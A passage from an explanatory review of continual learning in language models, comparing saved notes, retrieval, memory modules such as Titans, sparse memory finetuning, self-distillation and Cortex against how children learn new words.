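| Notes that the model keeps updating | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that special memory systems do worse than keeping everything. The margins support this for notes and the playbook, but Mem0 gained as much as the full history did. The sequences also had only tens of questions each, which favours keeping everything. An assistant that works with someone for a year could not keep everything. The two models date from February and March 2026, and newer ones may gain more.

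A model with fixed weights can also forget when new notes overwrite old ones, much as new training overwrites weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions based on its results. GEPA raised the score on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared once the instructions had adapted to biology questions. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) also found that written memories used with an unchanged model were prone to forgetting and generalised poorly.

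Retrieval avoids some of this rewriting by storing everything and fetching only what is relevant to a question. Standard retrieval looks for passages that resemble the question, so it can miss an answer that depends on two passages together. HippoRAG, published in 2024, addresses this with a method modelled on the hippocampus. A language model first turns the stored passages into a web of linked names and facts. The names in a question are then activated, the activation spreads along the links, and the system fetches the passages with the strongest activation. If one passage says that Lena's favourite animal is the okapi and another says that okapis live in the Congo, the link through "okapi" connects Lena to the Congo. This resembles the step in McClelland and colleagues' theory in which the hippocampus fills in a whole memory from a part of it.

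Shenfeld and colleagues' model answered 91% of questions about recent events completely correctly when the software always supplied the right article, which suggests how well retrieval could work at best. A real system has to find the article first, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it may overlook experiences that are only indirectly relevant.

### Memory modules that change during use

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, add a small network to a language model and let its weights change while the model reads. The rule resembles ordinary training:

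$$M_t = M_{t-1} + S_t, \qquad S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell(M_{t-1}; x_t)$$

$M$ stands for the weights of the memory module, $x_t$ for the latest piece of text and $\nabla \ell$ for the steepness of the module's error on that text. Behrouz and colleagues call this steepness "surprise" because it is large for text unlike anything the module has stored. The term $\eta_t S_{t-1}$ carries some surprise forward. If a story mentions a zebra in the kitchen, for example, the next sentences may be unsurprising themselves but still worth storing. Old content in the module also decays. Behrouz and colleagues report that models with this module outperform standard ones that can see the same amount of text at once, and can handle inputs of more than two million tokens (words or pieces of words).

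Google had published no code for Titans, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, built a small version. The memory module helped, raising a ranking score for predicting which film a person would watch next from 0.34 to 0.44, though an established system scored 0.45. They then froze everything except the module and kept training it on news articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further training slowly made it worse. A small model may understate what Google's can do, but the result suggests that a memory cannot add much if the rest of the network never learns to use it.

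Such a memory does not necessarily last, either. *ATLAS* (2025), a later design of the same type, notes that typically nothing carries over to a new context after the memory is cleared, and therefore calls the process memorising rather than training. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) warns against treating better next-word prediction as evidence of persistent memory, and recommends comparing these modules with saved notes that contain the same information.

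Nested Learning gives different parts of a network different update speeds. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) adds a consolidation phase to Hope, a model built on this idea, and tests it on learning to translate new languages one after another. The paper attributes the improvement over in-context learning to storing what the model learned from its input as lasting changes to its weights.

### Changing only a few weights

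Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, reduce interference by keeping most weights fixed. They replaced one layer of a language model with a million memory slots, of which each token uses only a small number. When the model learns something new, training changes only the slots that the new material uses heavily and ordinary text rarely uses. Each slot gets a score:

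$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{uses of this slot in the lesson}}{\text{uses of all slots in the lesson}} \times \ln\frac{B+1}{b+1}$$

$B$ is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, here 1,000, and $b$ is the number of those in which the slot was active. Suppose a lesson about zebras involves 10,000 slot uses. Slot 1 accounts for 40 of them but is also active in 900 of the ordinary batches, so it probably handles something general, such as grammar. Slot 2 accounts for only 10 but is active in just 4 ordinary batches. Slot 1 scores about 0.0004 and slot 2 about 0.0053, so training changes only slot 2.

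The model learned 1,000 trivia facts in sequence. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced its score on a separate set of general questions by 89%. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, reduced it by 71%, and the sparse method reduced it by 11% while the model learned as much. The model was small, with 1.3 billion weights, and each fact filled a training step with 64 rewordings of the same statement, so it did not learn from single examples. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to pretrained models and again reports fast learning with little forgetting, while ordinary fine-tuning badly damaged mathematical reasoning.

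### Moving the context into the weights

Context distillation trains what a model learns in context into its weights. In Shenfeld and colleagues' version, one copy of a model is given a question and a worked answer, while another copy is given only the question and writes its own answer. Training moves the second copy's word probabilities towards those of the first. Because the second copy trains on its own answers, its weights need to change less than if it imitated someone else's text.

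One test used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model had not seen in pretraining. Some questions were directly about the articles, and others were indirect, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct article in the input | 91% | 100% |
| Training on the text of the articles | 9% | 7% |
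| Training on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |

Self-distillation also let one model learn three skills in a row without losing the earlier ones, which ordinary fine-tuning could not do. But self-distillation took about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and it did worse with a model of 3 billion weights, because a model that small learns little from the worked answers. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) cites work in which self-distillation sometimes harms mathematical reasoning.

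Zhang and colleagues, at the Chinese company ByteDance, explicitly based Cortex on the theory of complementary learning systems. The model reads new material and writes questions that the material might help answer later. It answers them with the material in view and is then trained to give the same answers without it. Training changes only a few added weights and leaves all existing ones frozen. During each later lesson, the model also practises its old questions, which is a form of replay.

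A model with 14 billion weights learned 50 new facts one at a time using Cortex. Afterwards it kept 88.9% of the improvement it got from having the facts in its input, compared with 28.5% for the best older method for editing facts. The first ten facts were still almost intact after 40 more, and performance on other material stayed at 99.8% of its original level.

Fifty short facts are easy to learn, however. When a model of 20 billion weights had to learn the manuals of 15 software packages together, the share fell to between 45% and 59%. Teaching a model to stop answering questions about certain people also damaged its knowledge of related subjects. The better of the two versions avoids interference partly by growing, as the object-learning system Monty does. It adds about 740,000 weights per fact, so about 19,000 facts would double the model's size.

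### Is forgetting still the main problem?

Lampinen thinks research on continual learning focused on forgetting for too long. Developers train language models in stages on very different material, from web text to conversations to problems with rewards. This would not work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before. Lampinen attributes the success of staged training mainly to the models' size and pretraining, which reduced forgetting in the experiments described earlier.

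The argument shows that developers can control interference in large models by taking precautions, such as phasing in new kinds of data gradually and penalising a model for drifting too far from its earlier answers. Lin and colleagues' 89% loss shows what can happen without precautions, although their model was small. Lampinen accepts that interference is still a problem.

According to Lampinen, cumulative learning remains hard for language models. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may then understand the earlier ones better. Language models have been trained on far more related material than any mathematician has seen, yet they do not learn an entirely new field as efficiently as that would suggest. Toddlers who were taught categories organised by shape did learn later ones faster.

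Lampinen sees two ways forward. Developers may only need to combine notes, retrieval and distillation, in which case the obstacle is mostly practical, since updating weights often, or separately for each user, is expensive. Or they may have to remove the sharp boundary between a model's current input and its weights. The brain has no such boundary, since connections between neurons change over anything from milliseconds to a lifetime, and memory for events works within a minute as well as over years. Lampinen adds that a model may not need continual learning to be useful, and that models with fixed weights have already produced new results in mathematics.

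Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed discuss their company Oak Lab in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton says that the phrase "continual learning" should be unnecessary, because all learning is continual. Their "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is far more complex than any learner or simulation of it, so whatever a model learned in advance is an approximation that it must keep correcting from its own experience. They call synthetic data a big mistake, which conflicts with methods such as Cortex that train on questions the model wrote itself.

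The hypothesis is plausible for things that no training set can contain, such as one company's database or one family's dog. But the corrections need not all go into the weights, since notes can hold many of them. Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which resets little-used units. Dohare and colleagues tested that method but did not measure memory for old tasks, so their results do not establish a cure for forgetting.

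### What the tests measure, and a child at the zoo

Asawa and colleagues test whether experience improves later performance, while Zhang and colleagues test how much of a known improvement survives without the original material. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight methods on one model with 8 billion weights and finds that the best one depends on how the world changes. Self-distillation kept its gains across three unrelated tasks, but when it was used to teach the model facts that had changed on Wikipedia, the model's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning from rewards handled changed facts better but failed to predict share prices, where the feedback was mostly noise.

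No single test covers all these questions. Asawa and colleagues included no method that changes weights, and Zhang and colleagues used 50 facts that the models did not have to discover. The tests also measure only how later learning affects earlier learning, and leave out the delay of weeks that matters so much for a child.

Suppose a four-year-old sees an okapi at the zoo and hears its name once. Her brain starts to change during the visit, without anyone having to write 64 versions of the sentence for her. She can look at the stripes on its legs, ask whether it is a zebra and use the answer at once. But she will probably forget the word within weeks if nobody repeats it, as most three-year-olds forgot "koba". If she does hear it again, each reminder can strengthen the memory and add to it.

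A language model that reads the same description will usually use the word correctly while the description stays in its input, but will retain nothing afterwards. A saved note would preserve the description exactly for years, but it would help only if the software found it when someone mentioned a striped animal without naming it. Distillation would store information about the okapi in the weights, where it would not fade with time, though later training might degrade it.

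A fair comparison would need an invented animal, because any large model's training data already includes text about okapis. The experimenter would teach the invented animal to children and models, then teach both some similar animals. A month later, the experimenter would test both on new pictures of the invented animal and on the animals each learner knew before the experiment.
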